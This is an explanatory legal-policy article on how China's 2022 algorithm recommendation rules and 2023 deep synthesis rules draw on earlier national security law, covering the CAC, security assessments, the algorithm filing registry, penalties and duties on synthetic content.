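# National security clauses in China's algorithm recommendation and deep synthesis rules

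## National security in Chinese internet law before 2022

China has two sets of binding rules on the algorithms that choose or create what people see online. The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Algorithm Provisions) took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover recommendation algorithms, the software that selects which posts, videos, products or delivery jobs to show to whom. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the Deep Synthesis Provisions) took effect on 10 January 2023 and cover synthetic text, images, audio and video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, led the drafting of both. Both ban uses that endanger national security and require services that can sway public opinion to file their algorithms with the state and carry out a security assessment.

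Most of the national security requirements in the algorithm recommendation and deep synthesis rules are older than the rules. The ban on content that endangers state security dates from 2000, and the security assessment dates from 2018. In 2019, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) first told platforms to build recommendation models that fit its content rules.

### The regulator and the rank of its rules

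The CAC is unusual among government agencies because it combines a state office with the staff of a Communist Party body. It began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set up to manage online content and news. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, traces the history from there. In 2014 the Party created a leading group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping, and the office merged with that group's staff. In 2018 the Party upgraded the group to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, also chaired by Xi.

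The CAC and that commission's office are "a single institution with two nameplates," in the State Council's phrase, formally under the Party's Central Committee. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, in an interview with Kuo (2023), *In a League of Its Own*, likewise said the CAC houses the commission's secretariat. It is hard to tell how much the commission itself decides. According to DigiChina, nobody had publicly reported any of its meetings as of August 2022.

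Both Provisions are departmental rules, the lowest of the three national tiers of legislation below the Constitution. The Legislation Law sets this ranking. Its current text is available in English as China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023).

| Tier | Who makes it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laws | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | National Security Law (2015), Cybersecurity Law (2016) |
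| Administrative regulations | State Council | Measures on internet information services (2000) |
| Departmental rules | Ministries and similar bodies, alone or jointly | Content governance provisions (2019), Algorithm Provisions, Deep Synthesis Provisions |

A departmental rule can only implement a law or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Without such a basis, a department may not use a rule to reduce people's rights, add to their duties or widen its own powers. The same limit appears in LexisNexis China's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017), which applied when the CAC drafted both Provisions. A duty that the CAC imposes in the name of national security therefore needs a basis in higher law, which the older texts below provide. The State Council may also change or annul any departmental rule it finds inappropriate. When a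 matter falls under several departments, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or make the rule jointly, which helps explain why other agencies co-signed both Provisions.

There is some doubt whether the CAC can make departmental rules. DigiChina points out that the laws that empower the CAC mention it separately from "State Council departments", and that the 2021 privacy law refers to "CAC provisions" instead of using the usual term for departmental rules. In 2019, a Harbin court held that the city's cyberspace office was not an administrative organ that people could sue. The doubt probably matters less for the two Provisions, since ordinary ministries also signed them. The 2023 text of the Legislation Law also extends rule-making power to "bodies prescribed by law", a phrase broad enough to include the CAC.

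### What "national security" means

Article 2 of the National Security Law of 2015 defines national security as a condition in which certain interests are free from danger and from internal or external threat, together with the capability to keep them so. These interests are state power, sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the welfare of the people, sustainable economic and social development, and the state's "other major interests". The Hong Kong government's English version has "relatively free from danger", while DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) omits "relatively". The definition is very broad in both versions. It puts the political system first, includes threats from inside the country, and leaves the list of interests open-ended.

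Later articles bring online speech within national security. Article 23 lists keeping the initiative in "the ideological area" among the tasks of safeguarding national security, and Article 25 adds stopping the spread of unlawful or harmful information on networks. Treating a news feed as a security matter is therefore consistent with the statute.

The doctrine behind the definition is holistic national security, which Xi set out in a speech on 15 April 2014. In the speech, published in English as *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), he told the Party to make national security its top priority in order to secure its own leadership. Jin (2015) counted eleven fields of security in the doctrine, starting with politics and territory. The count has since grown to twenty, according to Our China Story's *"A Holistic Approach to National Security" was proposed*. Article 3 of the National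 Security Law gives the fields unequal standing, with the security of the people as the purpose, political security as the foundation, and economic, military, cultural and social security in supporting roles.

The official position has not changed since. A white paper of May 2025 still treats political security as the "root", as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*. In the same white paper, the Chinese government (2025) objects to "overstretching the concept of national security", which is somewhat at odds with a doctrine that covers twenty fields.

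Xi gave the 2014 speech at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission. Xinhua's *Xi Jinping to Lead National Security Commission* (2014), a report by the state news agency, describes the commission as a Party organ that answers to the Politburo and handles decision-making, deliberation and coordination on national security work. The National Security Law gives a "national security leading body", which it does not name, the job of guiding strategy and receiving risk reports from departments. Neither text mentions drafting internet rules, so neither shows that the commission had a hand in the algorithm rules. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who interviewed advisers to the drafters, concluded that both Provisions appear to come from the CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law. His *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) describes a process involving mid-level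 officials, academics, journalists and companies, with top leaders giving only general direction.

### From banned content to banned activities

The content ban originates in the State Council's 2000 Measures on internet information services. Article 15 lists nine kinds of content that a provider may not produce, copy or spread. The second, in China Daily's English text, *Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures* (2019), is information that "compromises State security, divulges State secrets, subverts State power or damages national unity". Under Article 16, a provider that finds such content on its site must stop transmission at once, keep the records and report to the authorities. A commercial provider that breaks the ban can lose its operating permit, and the police or the state security authority can punish violations that fall short of a crime. The Measures also required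 non-commercial websites to file their basic details with the telecoms authorities, an early form of the filing (备案) that the CAC later applied to algorithms.

The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 widened the ban. Article 15 of the Measures binds providers and concerns information. Article 12 of the law, in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), binds "any person and organization" that uses networks, and it forbids *activities* that endanger national security, national honor and national interests. That shift matters for algorithms, because a ranking system can do harm in the authorities' eyes without carrying a single illegal post. (Since an amendment of 2025 the law also names holistic national security as a guiding principle, as CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, translates it.)

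The law also requires network operators to delete prohibited information and report it. An operator that fails to do so faces a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, and possibly the closure of its site, if it refuses to correct the failure or the case is serious. Article 28 requires operators to give technical help to police and state security organs that are protecting national security or investigating crimes.

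In December 2019 the CAC restated the ban in a departmental rule, the *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2019), which took effect on 1 March 2020. The English text cites the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the 2000 Measures as its basis. Its list of illegal content has eleven items, with new entries on terrorism and on insults to heroes and martyrs, but the item on national security repeats the 2000 wording almost unchanged. For the penalty on platforms that spread illegal content, the rule refers to the Cybersecurity Law and the Measures, as expected of a departmental rule, which can create few penalties of its own.

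The rules on algorithms, deep learning and virtual reality were new. Article 11 encourages platforms to fill prominent places such as homepages and hot-search lists with approved material, for instance on Party policy and "socialist core values", and forbids them to show vulgar or sensational content there. Article 12 obliges any platform that personalizes its feed by algorithm to build a recommendation model that meets these requirements, with a mechanism for human intervention. It is unclear from the text how far this turns the encouragement into a duty, though Sheehan reads it as one. Article 23 bans the use of deep learning or virtual reality for activities that the law already prohibits.

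### The 2018 security assessment

The filing and assessment duties in both Provisions apply only to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capability". The phrase got its working definition in November 2018, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued the *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services*.

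Article 2 covers forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini programs, along with any service that adds such a function. A shopping app that adds live streaming would therefore qualify. The article also covers every other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can move people to carry out specific activities. There is no minimum number of users, and the provider's intentions are irrelevant. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a March 2022 commentary from the Cyberspace Administration of China, states that such services carry extra duties "because they involve national security risks".

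A provider must assess itself, or hire someone to do so, before it launches a service of this kind or adds such a function, and before it brings in new technology that greatly changes the service's power over opinion or mobilization. It must also do so after the fact, and report within 30 working days, in three situations: user numbers have grown enough to change that power, illegal content has spread in a way that exposes weak controls, or the authorities have demanded an assessment in writing. The assessment concentrates on eight matters:

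- the staff in charge of security and content review
- checks on users' real identities
- logs of users' accounts, actions and network addresses, and records of what they post
- measures against illegal content in account names, posts, comments, forwards and groups
- technical measures to protect personal information, stop illegal content from spreading and keep mobilization functions under control
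- a system for complaints and reports
- arrangements to give cyberspace regulators technical and data support
- arrangements to give the same support to police and state security organs

The assessment tests whether a company can identify its users, find and remove what they say, and help the state when asked. It does not cover how an algorithm ranks or selects content.

The company submits its assessment report through a national online platform to the cyberspace administration or the police at prefecture level or above. Officials first review it on paper. They can order a fresh assessment if parts are missing or the method is plainly wrong, and can inspect the company on site. If a service carries major risks or may affect state security, authorities at provincial level or above must convene experts to examine it. If a company refuses to do an assessment, officials only publish a warning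 about the service's risks and inspect it, and any penalty has to come from other laws.

This procedure is separate from the national security review in Article 59 of the National Security Law, which covers matters such as foreign investments, key technologies and major construction projects.

### Why regulators turned to recommendation algorithms

The dispute over news algorithms began with Jinri Toutiao, an app made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. By 2016 Toutiao was China's most popular news app, and an algorithm chose what each reader saw. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was not a media company, should not teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. Within weeks the *People's Daily*, the Party's flagship newspaper, replied that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms, as Sheehan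 recounts.

In September 2017 the newspaper's website published articles attacking recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. The China Story's *Arguing with Robots* translates the first headline as "We cannot allow algorithms to decide content". That article proposed putting a good editor back in place of the robot. The second argued that feeds trap readers in an "information cocoon", and the third dealt with copyright.

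Regulators then punished the company. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its social news channel with one devoted to the Party's "new era". In April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently shut another ByteDance app, a joke-sharing service, that same month, and Zhang apologized publicly.

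Some of the criticism was not political, since Toutiao did carry deceptive medical advertisements and near-pornographic content. But Sheehan argues that the lasting concern was control, because the Party had always been able to hold someone responsible for putting a story on the front page, and now it could not. This explanation fits the 2019 rule, which demanded human intervention, better than any based on vulgarity alone. Other grievances emerged later. Advisers told Sheehan that a September 2020 magazine exposé about delivery riders whom algorithms pushed into running red lights led to the worker protections in the Algorithm Provisions.

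In December 2020 the Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on its list of internet matters that needed legislation. In August 2021 the Party's Publicity Department and other agencies called for "comprehensive governance" of recommendations to stop "erroneous content", according to Caixin's *Algorithms in the Crosshairs as Authorities Issue New Commentary Guidelines* (2021).

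On 17 September 2021 the CAC, the Publicity Department and seven other agencies signed the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), which DigiChina translated into English. The agencies gave themselves about three years to build a system of algorithm monitoring, security assessment and filing, with supervision graded by risk. Assessors were to examine the algorithms' mechanisms, which the 2018 procedure had not covered, and study the ideological risks the algorithms create. The Opinions do not use the phrase "national security", but they refer to "ideological security", which is part of national security under the 2015 law.

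Opinions of this kind are normally not enforceable against companies, but the binding text was already in draft. The CAC had published it for comment on 27 August. It signed the final version on 31 December 2021, together with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator.

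## The 2022 algorithm rules and the filing registry

The Algorithm Provisions cover more than recommendation in the everyday sense. Article 2, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), applies them to internet information services in mainland China that use any of five types of algorithm, or "other such algorithmic technologies". The 30 entries in the CAC's first list of filed algorithms, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单* (2022), give an idea of what each type means in practice.

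| Type of algorithm | Entries | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalized recommendation | 17 | The feed of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok |
| Search and filtering | 4 | Baidu's web search |
| Ranking and selection | 4 | The "hot search" chart of Weibo, a microblogging service |
| Dispatching and decision-making | 3 | Meituan's matching of delivery orders to riders |
| Generative or synthetic | 2 | Kuaishou's tool for restyling users' photos and videos |

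The other generative entry is a function in the messaging app DingTalk that turns voice messages into text. The CAC's rules therefore covered generative algorithms before it had separate rules for deep synthesis. They did not cover the state's own algorithms, since, as Creemers pointed out in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), the rules concern internet information services and are not directed at government bodies.

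### Changes from the August 2021 draft

The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), left enforcement to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its provincial offices. The CAC adopted the final text, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), on 16 November 2021. It added the telecoms, police and market regulators as enforcers, with the CAC as coordinator. A new Article 15 forbids companies to use algorithms for monopolistic conduct, which DigiChina links to the addition of the market regulator. Article 13 now requires a permit for online news services and bans synthetic fake news, and Article 19 protects elderly users.

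The final rules weakened some of the draft's protections for users. The drafters removed a ban on discriminatory user tags. The draft also gave users seriously affected by an algorithm the right to demand an explanation and a remedy. Article 17 of the final rules instead requires the company to explain itself and bear the related liability "according to the law". Measures to break up runs of similar content, which were compulsory in the draft, are only encouraged in the final rules.

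The language on national security hardly changed between the draft and final versions. Both list it as a purpose in Article 1 and ban activities that harm it in Article 6. The final Article 6 also bans harm to the "social public interest" and adds a duty to curb "harmful information", which the Provisions treat separately from unlawful information.

### The security provisions

Article 1 lists national security among several purposes, along with promoting socialist core values and protecting people's lawful rights. It cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the 2000 Measures as its legal basis. It does not name the National Security Law, which the 2019 content rule cited. That law could be covered only by the closing reference to "other such laws".

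Article 6 is the national security clause. Its first paragraph requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party term for uplifting and politically approved content. The second paragraph forbids them to use recommendation services to spread information that the law prohibits, or for activities that harm national security, disrupt economic or social order, or infringe other people's rights.

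Article 9 sets out how companies must enforce the content ban. They must keep a database of features for recognizing unlawful and harmful information, and must label any unmarked synthetic content before letting it circulate further. When they find unlawful information, they must stop transmitting it, delete it, keep records and report it, much as the 2000 Measures required. Article 10 bars companies from recording unlawful or harmful keywords as interests in user profiles and recommending content on that basis.

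Article 14 most directly addresses the fear that algorithms can shift public opinion even when no single post is illegal. It bans fake accounts, likes, comments and shares. It also bans using algorithms to hide information, over-recommend it, or manipulate charts, search results and hot-search lists in ways that influence public opinion online or evade supervision. But Article 11 requires companies to have a mechanism for manual intervention and to show "mainstream" information on front pages and in hot-search lists. Together, the two articles require companies to steer opinion in authorized ways while forbidding them to steer it in any other way. In its entry on the *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单*, Tencent openly describes an algorithm for top news stories that selects "high-quality" items and ranks them through an "intervention strategy".

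The supervision chapter starts with grading. Article 23 tells the CAC and the other agencies to manage providers by grade and category, according to:

- the service's public opinion properties or social mobilization capability
- the type of content
- the number of users
- the importance of the data
- how far the service interferes with users' behaviour

Creemers compared this grading to the Multi-Level Protection System, an older scheme that grades critical networks. The Provisions do not specify the grades. According to the March 2022 commentary from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the grading lies mainly in the extra duties for services that can sway public opinion and in the special rules for minors, the elderly, workers and consumers.

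Article 27 requires services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capability to conduct a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations". This evidently means the 2018 procedure, which uses the same test. Under Article 28, the CAC, the police and the other regulators assess and inspect services and can set a deadline for corrections. It also requires companies to keep network logs and provide the "necessary" technical and data support. Under Article 29, inspectors must keep personal information and trade secrets confidential.

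### Penalties

The penalties in Article 31 of the Provisions apply only where no law or administrative regulation already sets a penalty. Officials first issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the breach. If the company refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they order it to suspend updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $15,000 at the time). Suspending updates would probably harm a news app much more than the fine.

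Article 32 covers the remaining duties, including the national security clause. It sets no penalty and requires regulators to act under "relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules".

| Duty | Article | Where the penalty comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not using algorithms to harm national security | 6 | Other laws and rules (Article 32) |
| Keeping a database to recognize unlawful content, labelling synthetic content | 9, first paragraph | Article 31 |
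| Stopping, deleting and reporting unlawful content | 9, second paragraph | Other laws and rules (Article 32) |
| Not manipulating rankings to influence opinion | 14 | Article 31 |
| Filing the algorithm | 24 | Article 31 |
| Conducting a security assessment | 27 | Other laws and rules (Article 32) |
| Cooperating with inspectors | 28, second paragraph | Other laws and rules (Article 32) |

Under the Provisions, a company that fails to file risks a fine but one that endangers national security does not, largely because of the limits on departmental rules. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on administrative penalties dated 15 November 2021, allows a department to create a fine only where no law or administrative regulation exists yet, normally up to 100,000 yuan. Where a higher law already fines the conduct, a departmental rule has to stay within that law's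 range. Filing an algorithm was a new duty with no penalty in higher law, so the CAC could set a fine, and it chose the maximum. The draft had capped the fine at 30,000 yuan, the limit that Creemers traced to 1996 and expected the government to raise.

Harm to national security was already punishable under other laws, often more severely. For instance, the Cybersecurity Law's minimum fine for failing to remove prohibited information equaled the maximum fine in the CAC's own rules. A breach of Article 6 can therefore be serious even though it carries no fine, but a regulator who wants to punish one has to find a second provision that fits the conduct.

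Skipping the security assessment is much harder to punish than failing to file, because Article 32 leads back to the 2018 procedure, which has no fine of its own either.

Under this arrangement, the penalties for breaching Article 6 can also change without an amendment to the article. In July 2026 the CAC proposed replacing the country's basic regulation on internet information services, which has 27 articles, with one of 94, as reported in MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). If the new regulation is adopted, regulators could also use any of its penalties that fit the conduct for breaches of Article 6.

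### Does the national security clause add anything?

On one view, Article 6 is standard wording and bans nothing new. The Chinese text supports this, because the phrase "prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" qualifies the whole list of activities, including those that harm national security. Article 6 would then cover only what a higher law already forbids, in this case Article 12 of the Cybersecurity Law. Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET had a similar impression of the draft as a whole. She told DigiChina that much of it was "common sense stuff", such as telling providers to comply with the law, and found the measures written specifically for recommendation algorithms more interesting.

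*Great Disappearance Acts* (2026), an article on generative search and shadow banning, argues that the reference to other laws in Article 1 of the Provisions includes copyright, trademark and unfair competition law, so an algorithm should not push infringing content. Here too, the Provisions apply a prohibition from existing statutes to algorithms.

Other commentators focus on the ban's vagueness rather than its novelty. In September 2021, Fortune wrote that loosely defined phrases such as "positive energy" give regulators broad cover to crack down as they like. Companies then police themselves because they never know what is allowed. Micah Musser, in CSET's *Don’t Assume China’s AI Regulations Are Just a Power Play*, agrees that the wording creates a "large discretionary ambit" but gives a milder explanation. Regulators who know that they lack technical expertise, and that the technology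 moves fast, may avoid specific requirements and keep the power to punish only the clearest abuses. Musser compares this to the European Union's draft AI Act, which at the time required training data to be "free of errors", a standard that few companies could meet. He also draws on legal scholar Richard McAdams's argument that law can work by communicating, so companies can learn from a vague rule what the government cares about even if nobody enforces it.

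The two views are compatible, and both seem largely right. Article 6 adds no new offence, but it borrows the concept of national security, which the National Security Law defines very broadly, and so gives officials similarly broad discretion. The penalty structure limits that discretion, since officials cannot fine a company under Article 6 alone. Article 14 gives them more room to act, because "influencing online public opinion" is about as vague as "harming national security" and carries a fine and a suspension of updates. A regulator worried about a hot-search chart's effect on public opinion would probably find Article 14 more convenient.

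### How filing works

The Provisions do not define the public opinion test that decides who has to file, but the first list of filed algorithms suggests a broad reading. Besides news and video feeds, it includes two job-matching algorithms, a parenting app and a system that predicts when a parcel will arrive. Linklaters' *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed* counts 24 companies on the list, all with consumer services, and leaves open whether they filed early by their own choice or because someone else expected them to. It is therefore unclear whether the parcel system had to be filed.

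The procedure in Articles 24 to 26 runs as follows:

1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. All of this goes through the online algorithm registry.
2. The national or provincial cyberspace authority has 30 working days to reply. If the materials are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and explain why.
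3. The provider displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.
4. The provider reports any change to the filed information within 10 working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

Under Article 33, a provider that obtains its filing by concealing facts or submitting false materials loses the filing. In serious cases, it also faces the same suspension and fine as under Article 31.

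The registry requires much more information than Article 24 lists. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) reviewed its templates and instructions in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*. A company must submit its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, and a signed letter of commitment. It also describes how users reach the algorithm in the product, how many use it each month, and how they can control personalization.

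The self-assessment template depends on the type of algorithm. In the templates for recommendation, search and ranking, companies describe their safeguards for the diversity of content, and in the one for dispatching, they explain how they evaluate the algorithm's decisions. In Pi and colleagues' reading, the templates for recommendation and ranking concentrate on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, and national security is a focus of the generative AI templates instead. This is a little surprising, because national security risk was the official reason for making these services file.

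Sources disagree about what kind of legal act filing is. Pi and colleagues describe it as "pre-market approval" and write that deployment without a filing number is illegal. This is hard to reconcile with Article 24, which counts the filing deadline from the day the service launches, or with Article 25, which lets officials refuse a filing only if documents are missing. Pi and colleagues also call the review of ordinary algorithm filings a "procedural check", in contrast to the substantive review of large generative models. However, some app stores now require a filing number for new listings, which can make filing a condition of launch in practice. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, reports that disputes over the legal nature of filing have hindered the system, and proposes treating filing as a factual administrative act, roughly the making of an official record. Liu also finds that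 the limits of what companies must submit are unclear.

Companies have reasons to file besides avoiding the fine. Pi and colleagues found that several local governments tie subsidies to successful filings. In Shenzhen, the subsidy can reach 1 million yuan per algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for not filing.

### What the first filings revealed

The CAC published its first 30 filings in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022) examined them and the registry's user manual in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*. Most public entries were a single page of short answers under six headings, such as "Algorithm Operating Mechanism", with almost no meaningful detail.

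Weibo's hot search is a good example. The chart shows millions of users what others are talking about, and Articles 11 and 14 both mention features of this kind. According to the filing, the algorithm works like this:

hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du say that someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could more or less have guessed Weibo's formula. The formula does not specify how Weibo measures each kind of popularity or sets the coefficient, and an outsider could not use it to check whether Weibo favours approved topics or buries others. The Internet Governance Project's *Regulation of Algorithmic Regulation Begins* (2022) found the public entries not much different from what Facebook and YouTube already disclosed about their algorithms.

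Companies give the CAC more information than it publishes. Screenshots in the user manual show that they must name every open-source and self-built dataset they used to train the model, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They must also upload an "Algorithm Security Self-Assessment" as a PDF. Sheehan and Du could not see what it had to contain. They suspected that it dealt partly with control over public expression, because the filed algorithms included some that detect and remove illegal content, such as Baidu's content security algorithm, which screens what users post. The manual showed only the titles of two further sections, on the algorithm's "strategy" and on its risks and their prevention.

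Western press reports had suggested that companies might be handing over their source code. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) noted that the public list contained no code but that it was unclear how much the companies had revealed to regulators. Sheehan and Du concluded that filing did not appear to give the government access to the code or the algorithms. CSET reviewed the filing portals and reached the same conclusion, finding that many key items were optional, multiple-choice or limited to 500 characters. These findings concern only the filing form. Article 28 lets inspectors ask for technical and data support, and Musser notes that the government could demand access to algorithms under the National Security Law.

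The CAC's ability to use the information is also doubtful. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their systems to CAC officials using "a mix of metaphors and simplified language". Even experts struggle to say why a deep learning system makes a particular recommendation. Four years later, Pi and colleagues still could not observe how officials verify technical submissions, or whether they have the capacity to do so.

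Sheehan and Du nevertheless thought the registry was worth building for the CAC. They argued that officials had not known what they were missing before it existed, and that even a basic picture of the most influential algorithms would show them what to ask for next. Sheehan and Du compared the registry to China's early attempts to control the internet and social media. Outsiders often called those attempts futile, but the government tightened its controls step by step as it came to understand the industry.

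## From deep synthesis to generative AI, 2022 to 2023

The Deep Synthesis Provisions grew out of concern about deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people. Face-swap videos had caught the Chinese public's attention. In December 2019, shortly after issuing rules on online audio and video with two other agencies, the Cyberspace Administration of China told the press that people could use deepfakes to endanger national security, which created political security risks. Technology companies then lobbied for a less ominous name, and Sheehan credits them with moving regulators from "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis", a term that also turned out to cover far more.

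The CAC published a draft of the deep synthesis rules on its own in January 2022. Its explanatory note, which appears in Chinese in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), is mostly about defamation, fraud by impersonation and other illegal content. It adds that such abuse can even endanger national security. The industry and police ministries joined the CAC in signing the final text on 25 November 2022.

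### A definition that already covered chatbots

Article 23 defines deep synthesis technology as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English version in a database of AI laws, gives an open-ended list of six groups:

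- text, including style conversion and question-and-answer dialogue
- speech, including text-to-speech and voice conversion
- other sound, such as music
- faces and other biometric features in images and video, including face swapping
- other image and video content, including image generation and restoration
- digital characters and virtual scenes, including 3D reconstruction

The January draft already included "question-and-answer dialogue," which describes a chatbot fairly well. Image generation was added later. The fifth group in the draft included only editing, such as enhancement and repair, although the draft's general definition would probably have covered image generators.

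OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the three agencies signed the Provisions. China therefore had binding rules for this kind of service before most people had heard of it. In February 2023, before any draft rules on generative AI existed, *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, advised companies planning ChatGPT-style businesses that the existing algorithm rules applied to them.

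It was somewhat unclear whether "deep synthesis" differed from the "generative or synthetic" algorithms in the Algorithm Provisions. According to another Han Kun commentary, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), the registry settled the question in practice by merging the two into one menu option. Xie and Zhao also describe an early case of enforcement by a private company. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a major app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that they lacked the necessary permits and should make sure they complied with the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

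### Article 6 and the "image of the nation"

The national security clause is again Article 6. It forbids any organization or individual from using deep synthesis services for activities that "endanger the national security and interests" or "harm the image of the nation", among other things. It also forbids them from making or spreading information that the law prohibits.

Article 6 of the Algorithm Provisions binds only the companies that provide recommendation services. The deep synthesis rules also bind users, which makes sense because the user of a face-swap app decides what to make. This wider reach adds less than it seems to, however, because Article 12 of the Cybersecurity Law already bound everyone who uses networks.

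The words "interests" and "image of the nation" are new compared with the Algorithm Provisions. They are also missing from the January draft, whose list of forbidden activities repeats, word for word in Chinese, the list in the CAC's 2019 press answers. The drafters must have added them during 2022. Article 12 of the Cybersecurity Law already protected national interests and "national honor". The nation's image is close to its honor but arguably wider. A fake video of officials behaving badly might embarrass the country without threatening its security.

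As with the 2022 clause, the ban on harming the nation's image applies only where a higher law already prohibits the conduct.

The final article also replaced the draft's list of illegal content, which had included incitement to subvert state power, with a reference to existing law. It added a ban on fake news that applies to both providers and users.

### The assessment of sensitive tools

Article 15 has no counterpart in the Algorithm Provisions. It requires a security assessment from anyone who provides models, templates or similar tools that can generate or edit either of two kinds of material:

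1. biometric information, such as faces and voices
2. "special items, scenarios" and other non-biometric material with a possible bearing on national security, the country's image, or national or public interests

The assessment requirement depends on what a tool can do, regardless of how many people use it, whether it can sway public opinion, or whether anyone has misused it. The company may carry out the assessment itself or hire a professional body. The draft had covered only tools for editing such material, so, read literally, it would not have covered a program that generated a face from scratch. The final text added generation, along with the nation's image and national interests.

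The Provisions do not define "special items, scenarios" (特殊物体、场景, literally "special objects and scenes"), and lawyers writing at the time did not explain the phrase either. Duan, Xu and Wang (2022) repeated it from the draft in *虚拟数字人系列之六*, and Lu and colleagues repeated it from the final version.

The nearest official illustration of Article 15 is a draft Beijing standard on virtual digital humans, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求* (2026), which the city's police proposed. It gives "sensitive geographic markers" and "political symbols" as examples of what the scenes behind a digital presenter should not contain. The standard is weak evidence of what Article 15 means, because it is local and unfinished and does not cite the Deep Synthesis Provisions, but it does suggest what a police officer might look for in a scene.

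If a company offers an image generator that turns written descriptions into realistic pictures, a user could ask for warships off a Chinese port, or for a map that shows Taiwan as a separate country. The first is plausibly a scene that might involve national security, and the second might involve national interests or the nation's image. Because the tool can make such pictures, the company would have to assess it before anyone asked for one. The generator can presumably draw faces too, which would be enough by itself to require an assessment. A program that only adds furniture to pictures of empty living rooms would probably fall under neither part of the article. On this reading, the category for sensitive objects and scenes matters mainly for tools that make places or objects but not people, because general-purpose generators already fall under the category for faces.

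In early 2023, it was unclear what the assessment involved. Lu and colleagues consulted the regulators and learned that it was separate from the self-assessment report in an algorithm filing. There were no detailed rules for it and no channel for carrying it out through the authorities. Lu and colleagues suggested that companies assess themselves regularly and keep the evidence. Some companies preparing to list on the stock market had submitted reports under the 2018 procedure to meet the similar duty in the Algorithm Provisions, though Lu and colleagues considered the two requirements distinct.

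### The supporting duties

Most of the other duties make it easier to trace synthetic content or stop it early:

- **Real names (Article 9).** Providers must verify users' identities, for instance through a phone or identity card number, and may not let unverified users publish.
- **Review (Article 10).** Providers must review both what users enter and what the system produces, by machine or by hand. They must also keep logs, report unlawful or harmful content and act against the users responsible.
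- **Labels (Articles 16 to 18).** All output needs a mark that does not disturb its use. Content that might confuse the public, such as a cloned voice, also needs a conspicuous label. Nobody may remove either.
- **App stores (Article 13).** Stores must check an app's assessment and filing, and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.
- **New functions (Article 20).** Providers must conduct a security assessment when they launch a product or function with public opinion properties or social mobilization capability.
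- **Suspension (Article 21).** When regulators find a relatively large information security risk, they may require a company to suspend updates, new accounts or other services.

The review of inputs is the biggest departure from the 2022 Algorithm Provisions. A recommendation service deals with posts that already exist, whereas a deep synthesis provider can refuse a request before any content exists, and Article 10 makes it responsible for reviewing what users enter. Article 21 also allows suspension when there is only a risk, whereas the Algorithm Provisions use it as a penalty for a breach. The draft deep synthesis rules did not include this power and provided only for correction within a set time.

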